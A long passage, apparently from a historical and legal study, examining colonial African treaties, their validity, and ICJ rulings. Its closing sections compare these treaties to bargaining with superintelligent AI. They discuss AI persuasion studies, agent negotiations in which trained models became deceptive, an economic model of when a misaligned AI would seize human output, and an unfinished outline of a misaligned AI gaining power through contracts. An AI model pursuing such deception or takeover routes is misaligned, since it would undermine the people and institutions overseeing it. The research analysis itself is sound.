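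Huber's award is also the classic statement of intertemporal law, the rule that a court judges an act by the law in force when it happened. He applied the rule to Spain's discovery of Palmas in the sixteenth century, when sighting an island might have been enough to acquire it. But he added that the holder of a right must also meet any conditions the law later sets for keeping it. By the nineteenth century a state had to exercise authority over territory to keep it, and Spain had shown no sign of doing so on Palmas.

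Under the rule, a judge cannot strike down an African treaty of 1884 merely because modern law would forbid it. Huber's addition is less favourable to colonial powers, since it suggests that a title valid in 1884 could lapse once international law accepted the right of peoples to govern themselves.

### Western Sahara, 1975

The United Nations General Assembly asked in 1974 whether Western Sahara had been *terra nullius*, or ownerless, when Spain began colonising it in 1884. In *Western Sahara* (1975), the International Court of Justice answered that it had not, because its people, though largely nomadic, had tribes and chiefs competent to represent them. The judges relied on state practice rather than jurists' writings. In territories with organised societies, European governments had generally claimed sovereignty through agreements with local rulers, which the court called "derivative roots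 of title". Spain itself had relied on such agreements when it proclaimed its protectorate.

This went further than Huber, who had denied that contracts of this kind were titles in international law. It also undercut Westlake, since a title can derive from a ruler only if he had rights to transfer. The court did not decide whether Spain's agreements were lawful or what the chiefs had understood, because the General Assembly had not asked it those questions.

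### Old Calabar and the Bakassi peninsula, 2002

The court had to interpret one of Consul Hewett's protection treaties when Cameroon and Nigeria both claimed Bakassi, a marshy peninsula of about 1,000 square kilometres. According to Dawn's *Cameroon wins ICJ case against Nigeria* (2002), the area had rich fish stocks and was thought to hold major oil reserves.

The kings and chiefs of Old Calabar signed the treaty, on Hewett's usual terms, on 10 September 1884. In 1913 Britain and Germany drew a border that put Bakassi in German Cameroon. Nigeria argued that Britain could not give away territory it did not own. Cameroon relied on a doctrine that European governments had used against African rulers. It replied that Old Calabar had become a "colonial protectorate", whose territory the protecting power could cede without consulting its inhabitants.

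In *Land and Maritime Boundary* (2002), the International Court of Justice awarded Bakassi to Cameroon by thirteen votes to three. It held that the name "treaty of protection" did not settle a treaty's legal effect. Some protected countries, such as Morocco and Tunisia, had remained states, but in sub-Saharan Africa Britain had made such treaties with "important indigenous rulers exercising local rule" rather than with states. Britain had administered the Niger delta from the outset, later British lists of protected states did not include Old Calabar, and the court had seen no evidence that Old Calabar's chiefs protested in 1913. Nigeria could not say when Old Calabar had ceased to exist as a separate entity. The court therefore found that Britain had the power to fix the border under the law of the time, which intertemporal law required the court to apply.

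The *Dissenting opinion of Judge Koroma* (2002) contains the fullest objection. Abdul Koroma called the majority's conclusion "tantamount to a recognition of political reality" rather than an application of the treaty. The chiefs had given up the freedom to deal with other powers without British approval, but they had not authorised Britain to dispose of their land. Britain had also used the treaty against its European rivals, so it could hardly deny that the chiefs had been able to make one. Judge Francisco Rezek asked what right Britain had to govern Old Calabar if the treaty had no legal force. Bola Ajibola, the judge appointed by Nigeria, also dissented. Awn Al-Khasawneh voted with the majority because Nigeria had accepted the border after independence, but he rejected the majority's reasoning about the treaty.

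The dissenters had the better argument about 1884. The majority treated the agreement as a root of Britain's title but did not let its terms limit that title. Much of the majority's evidence was British conduct after the signing, so Britain's failure to treat Old Calabar as a state counted as evidence that it was not one. The law of the time was also less settled than the majority suggested, as Granville's account of protectorates and Hewett's assurance to Jaja show. Al-Khasawneh's narrower ground is more convincing, because Nigeria had for decades accepted the 1913 line in its dealings with Cameroon.

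### Fraud and error by the standards of the day

None of these rulings decided whether anyone had deceived a signatory. Intertemporal law would have allowed a court to consider this, because deceit was already a ground for rejecting an agreement when the treaties were made. William Hall wrote in his standard English textbook, first published in 1880, that fraud, or threats against the person negotiating, deprived a treaty of real consent. War against the state did not, because otherwise no defeated country could have made a binding peace. British officials also accepted that deceit could invalidate an agreement. Selborne had raised this objection to the Niger treaties, and Loch had raised it to Lippert's first grant.

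Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale fails this test, regardless of what effect the other powers' acknowledgement had. Either Antonelli committed fraud by deliberately leaving the obligation in the Italian text, or he and Menelik had never agreed on an obligation.

English contract law is a useful comparison for the companies' agreements, although it did not automatically govern documents signed in Africa. In *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869), the judges said that a man who cannot read is not bound by his signature if someone misreads the contract to him so badly that he hears a different kind of contract from the one he signs. The treaty at Bakundi comes very close to this, because the interpreter had presented it as a grant of trade.

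The Rudd Concession is harder to judge. An English court could have taken Rudd's spoken promises into account only if they were fraudulent. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the Court of Appeal held that a person commits fraud by lying about what he intends to do. If Rudd never meant to keep to the promised limit of ten white men, Lobengula had a good case for cancelling the concession. He would have had to reject it promptly and refuse its benefits. His notice of suspension and his refusal of the rifles would have helped him, but he kept taking the monthly payments, which a judge might have treated as acceptance.

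Error without deceit was a weaker ground for invalidating a treaty. In 1864 an English court refused to enforce a sale of cotton because the buyer and seller might have meant different ships called *Peerless*. Portugal and Dahomey similarly attached different meanings to the word "protectorate". But no European government was likely to accept misunderstanding alone as sufficient, because a large share of the protection treaties would then have failed. At least one of Peters's treaties had a simpler defect, since its signatory had no authority over the land he ceded.

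No independent court could hear such objections when they mattered. From June 1891, a proclamation quoted by Sumner barred courts in the company's territory from recognising any chief's grant without the colonial secretary's approval. He approved both the Rudd and Lippert concessions, and the judges of 1918 accepted his officials' inquiries instead of making their own.

### The modern rules

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which came into force in 1980, now lists the grounds on which a state can challenge its consent.

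| Ground | Modern rule | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Error (Article 48) | A state can withdraw consent if it was mistaken about an essential fact or situation, unless it helped cause the mistake or had warning of it. | Dahomey took a protectorate to mean a right to raise a flag. A mistake about a word's meaning might not qualify. |
| Fraud (Article 49) | A state can withdraw consent that another negotiating state obtained by fraud. | Italy's version of Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale |
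| Corruption (Article 50) | A state can withdraw consent if the other side corrupted its representative. | Thompson promised gifts to two of Lobengula's indunas, but the king made the decision, and Rudd did not represent a state. |
| Coercion of a representative (Article 51) | Consent obtained by acts or threats against the representative has no legal effect. | The Itsekiri chiefs signed aboard a British warship in 1894, though a court would need proof of a threat to them personally. |
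| Coercion of a state (Article 52) | A treaty is void if a state obtained it by force, or the threat of force, contrary to the United Nations Charter. | German warships secured the Sultan of Zanzibar's recognition of German claims in 1885. |

The convention's largest change is its rule on coercion of a state. Under nineteenth-century law, Barghash's recognition was valid despite the warships. The convention's rules on fraud and error are much closer to the older ones. A state can lose the right to rely on fraud, error or corruption if it learns the facts and then behaves as though the treaty still binds it.

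The convention does not apply to the agreements of the 1880s, because it covers only treaties between states made after it came into force for those states. Claimants must therefore rely on the law of the time.

### Borders, land and restitution

A court ruling that a chief had been deceived could now change very few African borders. In 1964 the Organisation of African Unity pledged its member states to respect the borders they had inherited. International courts apply a similar principle, *uti possidetis*, under which new states keep the boundaries they had at independence. Nigeria handed Bakassi to Cameroon between 2006 and 2008. Courts still decide border cases using agreements between European powers. In May 2025 the International Court of Justice relied on a Franco-Spanish convention of 1900 for the land border between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. It awarded three disputed islands to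 Equatorial Guinea as Spain's successor.

The older rulings have had more practical effect on land rights, including outside Africa. When the High Court of Australia recognised native title in *Mabo* (1992), Justice Gerard Brennan drew on *Amodu Tijani* and *Western Sahara* and rejected Sumner's scale of social organisation as discriminatory. A community can claim such land rights in a national court without challenging the state's sovereignty, although national legislation may have extinguished them.

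Claims for restitution are more difficult. In *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)*, van der Linden (2017) examines British, French and German treaties in Nigeria, Equatorial Africa and Cameroon, and asks whether the colonial powers systematically broke them. She treats the resulting colonisation as illegal, but the original parties may be impossible to identify today, and later events may have superseded their claims. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, so a signatory's descendants would also need a government to act for them or a national court willing to hear them. Their best argument would usually be that the colonial power broke the treaty, because they could rely on the treaty's text and later official records without having to prove what an interpreter said at the signing.

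## Whether the treaties decided the outcome

Legal defects in these agreements rarely stopped a European government from taking territory it wanted. One explanation is that the treaties were pretexts and that force settled who ruled Africa. Another is that the treaties changed events by determining which European claimant got a territory and by making it easier to take.

### The case that treaties were pretexts

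European powers could take a country without its ruler's signature. In 1899 Britain and France used the states of Darfur and Wadai to define a boundary between their territories, in what are now Sudan and Chad. The sultan of Darfur kept his army and fought the French over where his frontier lay. According to Paine and colleagues, the two powers settled the boundary in 1919, after Britain had deposed the sultan.

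Rulers who did sign often lost their independence anyway. Futa Jalon, in what is now Guinea, made a treaty with France in 1881, but French troops defeated the state in 1896. Jaja of Opobo had the most carefully limited treaty of any ruler on the Niger coast, but he still died in exile.

European claims on paper also failed when nobody could enforce them. In 1886 and 1887 Germany and France recognised Portugal's claim to the land between Angola and Mozambique, subject to the rights of other powers. Lord Salisbury refused to recognise any claim in the interior that Portugal had not occupied. Portugal could not meet this condition. In the 1870s its furthest post up the Zambezi had one officer and twenty-one soldiers (Galbraith, *Crown and Charter*, 1974). In 1890 Britain issued an ultimatum to stop Portuguese military operations near Lake Malawi.

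Some treaties were signed too late to have caused the decisions they supposedly justified. Germany recognised Uganda as part of the British sphere in July 1890, five months before Lugard obtained his treaty from Mwanga of Buganda.

### The case that treaties had effects of their own

Treaties led to expansion by governments that had not planned it. Bismarck refused to support Peters in October 1884 but accepted his claims the following February. The French parliament approved Brazza's agreement two years after he made it. Neither government would have had a claim to accept if Peters and Brazza had not brought home signed treaties.

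A treaty could also keep out rivals at very little cost. Portugal acknowledged the French protectorate over Futa Jalon in a border agreement, although France had almost no presence there. France thus kept other Europeans out for years before it paid for a conquest. The Niger company's treaties helped Britain in a similar way in 1890, when France accepted a line that left Sokoto to Britain.

Resistance came later where a ruler still hoped to bargain. Galbraith describes Lobengula restraining young warriors who wanted to kill the white men at Bulawayo. The company's settlers had been in Mashonaland for three years when war began in 1893. However, fear of a white army probably restrained Lobengula more than the concession did.

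In *Treaties, Borders, and the Partition of Africa*, Touval (1966) used examples of this kind to challenge the belief that Europeans ignored local conditions. He argued that both sides regarded at least some treaties as binding, and that some African rulers sought alliances with Europeans for their own political ends. European governments then used the treaties against their rivals. His cases prove that this happened, but they are not evidence of how often it did.

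### Conquest, ownership and cost

The two positions partly answer different questions. Whether Europeans would conquer most of Africa depended mainly on their weapons, their money and their fear of one another. Few states, if any, stayed independent because their treaties were well drafted. The Egba came closest, keeping their own government until 1914.

It was much less certain which European power or company would rule a particular place. Several of them had enough force to take it, but none wanted to fight the others over it, so a treaty could decide who got it. Treaties also affected how soon a government had to pay for soldiers and officials, and how much resistance they met. The company's treaties with Sokoto could therefore greatly affect the border between British and French territory while having very little effect on whether the caliphate survived.

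### Peters's accepted and rejected treaties

The East African chapter of Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025) compares two sets of treaties that Carl Peters made for Germany, using the same method in neighbouring territories. Germany accepted the claims from the first set in 1885 but rejected those from the second in 1890. These shared features therefore cannot explain the different results.

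The pretext for the second expedition was the rescue of Emin Pasha, a German-born official whom the Mahdist revolt had cut off in southern Sudan. Privately, Peters called it "a large-scale colonial, political enterprise". Bismarck now opposed him openly. German and British ships were blockading the coast because of a rising against Peters's company, and he lost his weapons to the blockade. He got past the ships in June 1889 with little more than a hundred men, and plundered and burned villages on his way inland through Kenya. Emin had already left with a British expedition, but Peters kept going and made between eight and ten protection treaties. In February 1890, the king of Buganda would agree only to a treaty of friendship.

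In May the German foreign minister assured Britain that his government would treat anything Peters did as "null and void". Germany gave up its claims in Kenya and Uganda under the Anglo-German agreement of 1 July. Peters heard the news when he reached the coast on 16 July and was too angry to speak.

Anderson argues that Germany accepted the first claims but abandoned the second because the risk of a quarrel with Britain had grown. That risk was low in 1885, when Britain needed German support over Egypt. By 1890 Britain had decided to stay in Egypt and regarded the whole Nile valley as vital, while Germany, worried about France and Russia, needed British friendship. Domestic opinion does not explain the difference, since it gave Berlin a reason to accept both times. Colonial expansion was popular in 1885, and Peters himself was famous by 1890. The leaders' own views on colonies do not explain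 it either. Bismarck accepted the first claims although he disliked colonial ventures, and Wilhelm II abandoned the second although he wanted a larger empire.

Two cases cannot isolate a single cause, especially since Germany had agreed by 1889 that much of Kenya lay in the British sphere, while no such agreement covered Usagara in 1884. Even so, the German government did not base its decisions on how well the chiefs had understood the terms. The treaties gave it a claim that it could take up or drop. In 1885 this changed the outcome, because Bismarck would not have sent an expedition himself but readily accepted the results of one.

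### Private buyers of sovereignty

Peters was one of many private treaty-makers. Press, in *Rogue Empires*, describes hundreds of deeds from 1882 to 1885 by which European businessmen and firms claimed to have bought political rights from African rulers. He traces the idea of buying such rights to Borneo, where the British adventurer James Brooke became rajah of Sarawak in 1841 by agreement with the sultan of Brunei. Europeans usually treated the African rulers' understanding of the deeds as irrelevant. In *How to Start an Empire*, a 2017 Toynbee Prize Foundation interview, Press recalls finding many differently worded versions of what should have been one uniform treaty.

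According to Press in Stanford News' *Stanford historian follows trail of mercenary European adventurers* (2017), companies and individuals had political control of 30.7 per cent of Africa's land at one time or another. This makes private treaty-making central to how Europeans took the continent. The figure is weaker evidence that the treaties caused the result, because it includes land acquired by any means, presumably including Matabeleland, which a company conquered. It also does not show who would have taken the land if no company had.

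Press also found that many treaties contained terms on land and taxation that African rulers had asked for. When Africans later sued over broken terms, European governments generally won by arguing that their sovereignty, which they had acquired at least nominally through the same treaties, overrode their other obligations.

### What shaped the borders

Press thinks company rule contributed to "highly arbitrary borders", though he acknowledges that other experts disagree. Paine and colleagues ran two tests of the general claim that Africa's borders were arbitrary.

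They first divided the continent into more than 10,000 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator. For each square they recorded whether it contained a colonial border in 1960, a river, a lake, or the frontier of any of 46 African states that existed before colonisation. After allowing for geography and other influences, they found that the frontier of an African state raised a square's predicted chance of containing a colonial border from 14 to 24 per cent. Being wholly inside such a state lowered the chance from 16 to 7 per cent. The largest lakes raised the chance from 14 to 50 per cent.

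They then read treaties and diplomatic histories for all 107 borders between colonies. They judged that an older political frontier had directly affected 66 of them, including 47 where the frontier belonged to one of the African states in their data. Straight lines were the main feature of only 37 per cent of the 107 borders, and were far more common in deserts. What counts as a direct effect is partly a matter of opinion, but they published more than a hundred pages of notes on their decisions.

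The results are convincing evidence that African states influenced the borders, but they do not measure how much of that influence came through treaties. Even without a treaty, an army that conquered a kingdom would usually take all of it, and a power drawing lines between its own colonies had administrative reasons to keep a kingdom together. The individual histories are better evidence that treaties mattered. Britain used its treaties with the major Yoruba states to keep all of them inside Nigeria. The wider Yoruba region had no single ruler who could sign for it, so France could make credible claims further west.

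Some Africans changed borders without a treaty of this kind. In 1922 a proposed line between Belgian and British territory cut the region of Gisaka off from Rwanda. Rwanda's ruler, Musinga, campaigned against it with Belgian officials and the Catholic Church, and the two powers moved the border to the Kagera river.

### The main cases compared

| Signatory | Probable understanding | Deception | Repudiation | What settled the matter |
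|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iloo of the Tio, 1880 | Admitting a guest and ally | None proven; loose use of legal terms | None; he welcomed Brazza back | French ratification, then a deal with Leopold's association |
| Chiefs of Ngombi and Mafela, 1884 | Regular pay for keeping the peace and the road open | Probably a mild spoken account of a sweeping text | None known | Recognition of Leopold's association by other governments |
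| Usagara chiefs, 1884 | Friendship with a powerful stranger | Terms they could not check; doubtful authority to sign | None known by the chiefs; Zanzibar protested | German charter and warships |
| Jaja of Opobo, 1884 | Protection without loss of his markets | Officials ignored a written assurance | No; he relied on the treaty | His arrest in 1887 |
| Lobengula, 1888 | A few miners living under his law | Spoken promises left out of the text | Yes, from 1889 | Royal charter, then the war of 1893 |
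| Menelik, 1889 | An option to use Italy's diplomats | Two differing texts | Yes, from 1890 | Victory at Adwa |
| Lewanika, 1890 | An alliance with the Queen | A company agent posing as her envoy | Yes, from 1890 | The company kept its grant; he renegotiated |

The nature of the deception has little to do with the outcome shown in the last column. Antonelli's deception was the easiest to prove, yet Italy gave up its claim only after losing a battle. The chiefs in Usagara and on the Congo, who probably understood the least about what they were signing, had almost no effect on the European negotiations that followed.

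### Matabeleland without the Rudd Concession

If Lobengula had refused to mark Rudd's paper in October 1888, some company would probably still have applied for a charter. Galbraith found that Gifford and Cawston, Rhodes's London rivals, had drafted one the month before. Gifford asked the Colonial Office for a charter in January 1889, although his companies had no grant from Lobengula and only a mineral concession from Khama, due to expire within the year. Robinson advised that it would be dangerous to approve the charter then. He favoured Rhodes, but the lack of a grant from Lobengula gave him a respectable objection.

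The main difference would probably have been Rhodes's position in the company. Even without the concession, he had the money of De Beers and his gold company, and Robinson's support. The concession gave him something his rivals needed and made a merger on good terms much easier. Without it, he might have bought the rights Leask's group had obtained in July, as he later did anyway, or joined a company run from London. Gifford and Cawston also wanted quick profits but were less likely than Rhodes to plan private wars.

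The charter might also have come later, perhaps by a year or two. Ministers wanted an agreement they could cite, though not necessarily a sound one. Zimbabwe Field Guide's *The British South Africa Company* quotes Martin Meredith, who calls the Rudd Concession "a flimsy agreement".

A delay would have given the Boers more time. Some had sold their Transvaal farms to miners and were looking north for land. In 1882 Transvaal citizens had joined in quarrels between chiefs in Bechuanaland and set up two small republics there, and Boers might have tried the same among the Shona. But Salisbury maintained that the Transvaal had no right to the country, and Moffat's treaty of February 1888 already gave Britain grounds to object. The Boers could therefore have set up a republic in Mashonaland, but it probably would not have lasted long.

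Without the concession, Portugal might have kept a little more land in the east. Britain's case against the Portuguese claims depended on Lobengula's authority over the Shona, which Edward Fairfield of the Colonial Office doubted. His superior, Sir Robert Herbert, replied that Britain must not "open the door one inch to Portuguese claims". The concession helped Britain's case, but Britain could have made the same case from Moffat's treaty alone, and Britain had far more power than Portugal to enforce its view.

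The Ndebele would almost certainly have lost their independence anyway. Maund had reported in 1885 that 1,500 mounted men could drive them out. Four weeks before the concession, Shippard predicted that news of Mashonaland's gold would bring a rush that would settle the country's future "whether the Matabele liked it or not". Both men wanted Britain to expand, so their forecasts were partly wishes. But Galbraith thinks Lobengula also knew that his kingdom's isolation was nearly over. He could lead his people north across the Zambezi, or find one group of Europeans to keep out the rest.

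The Ndebele might have fared better as a Crown protectorate, on terms like Khama's. This would probably have spared them a war in which volunteers fought for Ndebele farms and cattle. Some officials in London favoured a protectorate, but Salisbury preferred to leave the cost to Rhodes.

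## What the cases suggest about bargaining with more capable AI

Lobengula dealt with people who knew far more than he did about mines, companies and the British government. Some writers expect humanity to face a similar gap if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. They worry mainly about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

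These writers usually draw on conquest in general. A January 2026 survey of historical precedents lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. Its examples of unequal power include Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru, the British in Australia and the East India Company. Its lesson is that a small group with better planning and coordination can take over a much larger society by capturing a few of its institutions. The survey's nearest parallel to the treaties is its account of Portuguese captains who used ships' guns to extract monopolies and concessions.

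The survey's passage on the Scramble for Africa does not mention agreements with African rulers. It describes European states imposing borders with little regard for local conditions, but the work of Paine and colleagues contradicts this for many of those borders. Because the survey is a collection of disasters, it also cannot show how often the weaker side held out, as Menelik did.

The treaties are evidence on a narrower question, what happens when a stronger party finds agreement easier than force. Researchers can already test parts of this question on language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots. They can measure how well these systems persuade people, and whether a better bargainer gets better terms without the other side noticing.

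### Persuasion by AI

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain and 19 AI models. Each model argued an assigned side of a political issue, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

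The same instruction made some models less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o followed it, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of producing so many claims. A person could be misinformed even though nobody had asked the system to deceive.

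In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were about as likely to think a partner had made things up when a large share of its claims were false as when a small share were.

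Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading limits the AI's influence on public opinion, but in a negotiation, persuasion only has to last until the other side signs. Lobengula suspended the Rudd Concession three months after marking it, but it still became the basis of a royal charter.

The participants in these political conversations risked nothing by changing their minds, so people defending their property would probably be harder to persuade. In a separate experiment with real money, the AI increased charitable giving by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, but each participant had only a £1 bonus to give away.

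In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants, chosen at random, saw a general warning before they talked to a model that was trying to change their beliefs, and the warning helped protect them. A negotiator could also slow the exchange by insisting on short written offers, though the AI might still be as persuasive as a trained debater.

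### Bargaining between unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company, which develops the Claude models, set up for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the bargaining without consulting the employees. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent based on Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, then its most capable.

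For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than Haiku agents did, and the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

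The volunteers were trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they had little reason to look for a bad deal. But they had seen the results of all four markets, while most African rulers could learn far less about what concessions sold for elsewhere. Lobengula's indunas, for example, had to ask two missionaries about this months after the king had signed.

AI agents do not always profit from knowing more than the other side. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents haggle over groceries such as rice and soap. Each agent had a limit beyond which it would lose money on a trade, and in some games only one side knew the other's limit. The informed agents misled their partners but still did worse than them, although economic theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain from a trade. When two agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 bargained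 and only the seller was informed, the buyer took about 69 per cent of the gain. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents accurately modelled the other side's preferences but did not reliably get better deals as a result.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its profit, it got better prices and became less honest, although nobody had rewarded it for deceiving. One version, trained as a seller, pushed the average price so high that buyers lost money by trading. Untrained models fail to exploit what they know, but this is only slightly reassuring because businesses have obvious reasons to train sales agents for profit.

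Training can also protect the side that has something to lose. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,049 games in which one AI agent asked another for money. The holder started with $100 and was instructed to keep as much as it could. Which agent held the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in how much changed hands, and which agent asked for it explained 2 per cent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent. Holders that refused the opening request lost least. Training a small model on the play of two holders that never lost reduced the share of the money it gave up from 95 per cent to 1 per cent.

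However, the askers in these games could not threaten or deceive, and a holder lost nothing by refusing. Lobengula, by contrast, thought the Boers might come even if he turned everyone away.

A friendly manner is no sign of fair terms either. Peters called his agreements in Usagara treaties of eternal friendship. MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the paper on the competition, links gratitude, positive language and asking questions with reaching deals and getting more from them. An agent that bargains purely for advantage could therefore have good reason to be warm.

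Fewer studies compare AI agents with people. In the bargaining games of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several language models made similar total gains within their own groups. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, outperformed humans in a group bargaining game.

### Why an agreement might hold

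Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, thinks that a misaligned AI would more likely compromise with people than fight them. War destroys resources and can fail, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing to divide what they would fight over. An AI system that could own property and sell its labour could buy what it wanted. It would also have a reason to respect weaker parties' property, because newer systems would one day overtake it and it would then want the same protection.

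Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, makes a related argument with a simple model. The superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants something that people produce, such as zinc. Thompson then weakens the human position step by step.

| Situation | What restrains the AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish theft, and find it worth the cost | The penalty | The AI pays the market price. |
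| The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals | People can move their production to a rival | It takes only part of the output. |
| The AI has no rivals | Taking everything would reduce later output | It taxes people. |
| The AI has only one chance to take anything | People produce the bare minimum unless it pays in advance | It pays in advance or leaves them alone. |

In the second and third situations, the AI's restraint depends on its patience. Suppose it gains S by seizing everything in the first period and a smaller amount, s, in every later period, because people then produce less. If it taxes them instead, it gains T each period. Its patience, δ, is the value, between 0 and 1, that it puts today on one unit received a period later. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore prefers to tax when δ is at least (S − T)/(S − s).

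With invented figures of 100 for S, 30 for T and 10 for s, the threshold is 70/90, or about 0.78. An AI with a patience of 0.9 would tax, because taxing is worth 300 to it and seizing is worth 190. But if machines took over much of the work and T fell to 12, the threshold would rise to about 0.98. The same AI would then seize everything, because taxing would be worth only 120.

The model therefore relies on human work staying valuable to the AI. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that even if the AI were better at producing zinc, it might leave the job to people and use its computing power for something more valuable. Thompson also expects an AI to be patient because it can have backups and no natural lifespan. The colonial cases suggest that security matters more than lifespan. Governments and companies hurried to claim territory because a rival might take it first, and an AI with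 rivals could have the same reason to hurry.

Thompson adapted the last situation from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits and traders in west central Africa before colonial rule. Producers there could protect themselves by selling on credit and keeping little worth stealing. This works only if the stronger side cannot force people to work, but Leopold's association had claimed unlimited labour in its treaty with Ngombi and Mafela.

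### What the weaker side could expect

Even a bargain that holds may be a poor one for the weaker party. Thompson accepts that slavery fits the model, since a patient owner would feed, educate and provide medical care for enslaved people. More generally, a party that can win by force has no selfish reason to concede more than it would lose by fighting. Maund's estimate of the force needed to drive out the Ndebele was a measure of that loss.

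Breaking a promise would also harm the AI less as it grew more capable, so it might stop keeping promises it had once had reason to keep. This happened to African rulers repeatedly. Britain respected Jaja's control of the inland markets, and later Egba independence, only while it had its own reasons to do so. Barnett's point about the rule of law has a similar weakness, because a legal order among the strong need not protect the weak. European governments mostly honoured one another's claims in Africa, but the Maasai found no court that would enforce their treaty.

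The weaker side might also be unable to judge what it was agreeing to. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow made humans serve them. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colony, so they farm anteaters to release and kill. The ants could not have ruled this out because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer is writing about instructions to an AI, but the same difficulty would apply to the clauses of a contract.

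The colonial cases are less extreme, because Mzisi knew the Kimberley mines and could make the indunas understand what Rudd's mines would involve. People dealing with a superintelligence might have nobody with comparable experience, and if Conitzer is right, even an explanation might not help them.

### Offers from people to AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want people to make the first offers early. A developer would promise a system money or other resources if it admits that its goals differ from the developer's or works honestly on safety. The offer is meant for a misaligned system capable enough to be useful but too weak to be confident of taking control. Such a system might prefer a small, certain reward to a risky attempt to take control.

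In these deals, the AI would be the party that struggles to check the terms. The developer controls what the system sees and can retrain it. Developers also test models with invented situations, so a genuine offer would look much like another test. If the developer broke its word, the system could not sue. To make such offers believable, a developer could publish a commitment never to lie in them and have an independent trustee hold the promised money. Legal rights for AI systems would offer stronger protection. Developers would also have a reason to keep their promises, since later systems could learn from public records whether earlier ones had received what they were owed.

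### Whether AI advisers would be more independent

Lobengula's check on documents failed partly because the people who could read them had interests of their own. An AI adviser has no mission station to protect or rival concession to sell, so for most contracts today it is likely to be more independent than Helm or Moffat was. It also costs little to consult. A king who asked one how many men a gold mine needs would probably get a sound answer.

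An AI adviser is much less independent if the other party is the company that built it, or an AI system from the same developer. Two copies of one model will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another copy adds little. Consulting models from competing developers would be better, but rivals can make a deal with each other, as Maund's employers did with Rhodes while Lobengula's envoys were on their way to London.

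People may also struggle to tell a good AI adviser from a bad one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants questions about science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of the questions with an adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an always-right AI adviser 67 per cent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong adviser 48 per cent of the time and the always-right one 38 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones.

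Someone considering a treaty or a long contract usually can't see its consequences until after signing, so it would be safer to first test an adviser on old agreements whose outcomes are known.

### Where people start from

The comparison with colonial Africa is weakest before bargaining begins, because people build and train AI systems and can partly inspect how they work. No African ruler could shape a concession hunter's character or read his private letters before signing. In the haggling experiments, a second AI model that knew both sides' limits could detect the fall in honesty after training for profit. These methods are imperfect, and a system that behaved well only when observed could defeat some of them.

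People and AI systems also share a language, because the models learn from human writing, so they would not need an interpreter to find a word for "cede". But a shared language would not have solved Lobengula's main problem, which was what an accurate translation left out.

The largest difference is that people now control the courts, the police and the armies. This puts them in the first of Thompson's situations, where a penalty can make trade more attractive than theft. Their position is closer to the British government's than to Lobengula's, and would become more like his only if they gave away or lost that control. The timing of any agreement would therefore matter a great deal. Khama bargained while Chamberlain could still refuse Rhodes, whereas Lobengula gave up his monthly £100 only when Jameson was already preparing for war.

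Control could also pass to AI systems without most people having any say. Peters treated one chief's mark as binding on all of Usagara. A government or company that gave an AI system authority over weapons, money or power supplies could similarly bind millions of people who had no part in the decision.

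## Legal instruments as a route to power for misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system might gain power over people without force or theft, by gathering resources and authority through contracts, companies and delegated powers that are each formally valid. Courts and other third parties could eventually defend its position as they would anyone else's. The colonial agreements suggest four steps by which this could happen.

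| Step | What an AI system might do | What happened in Africa |
|---|---|---|
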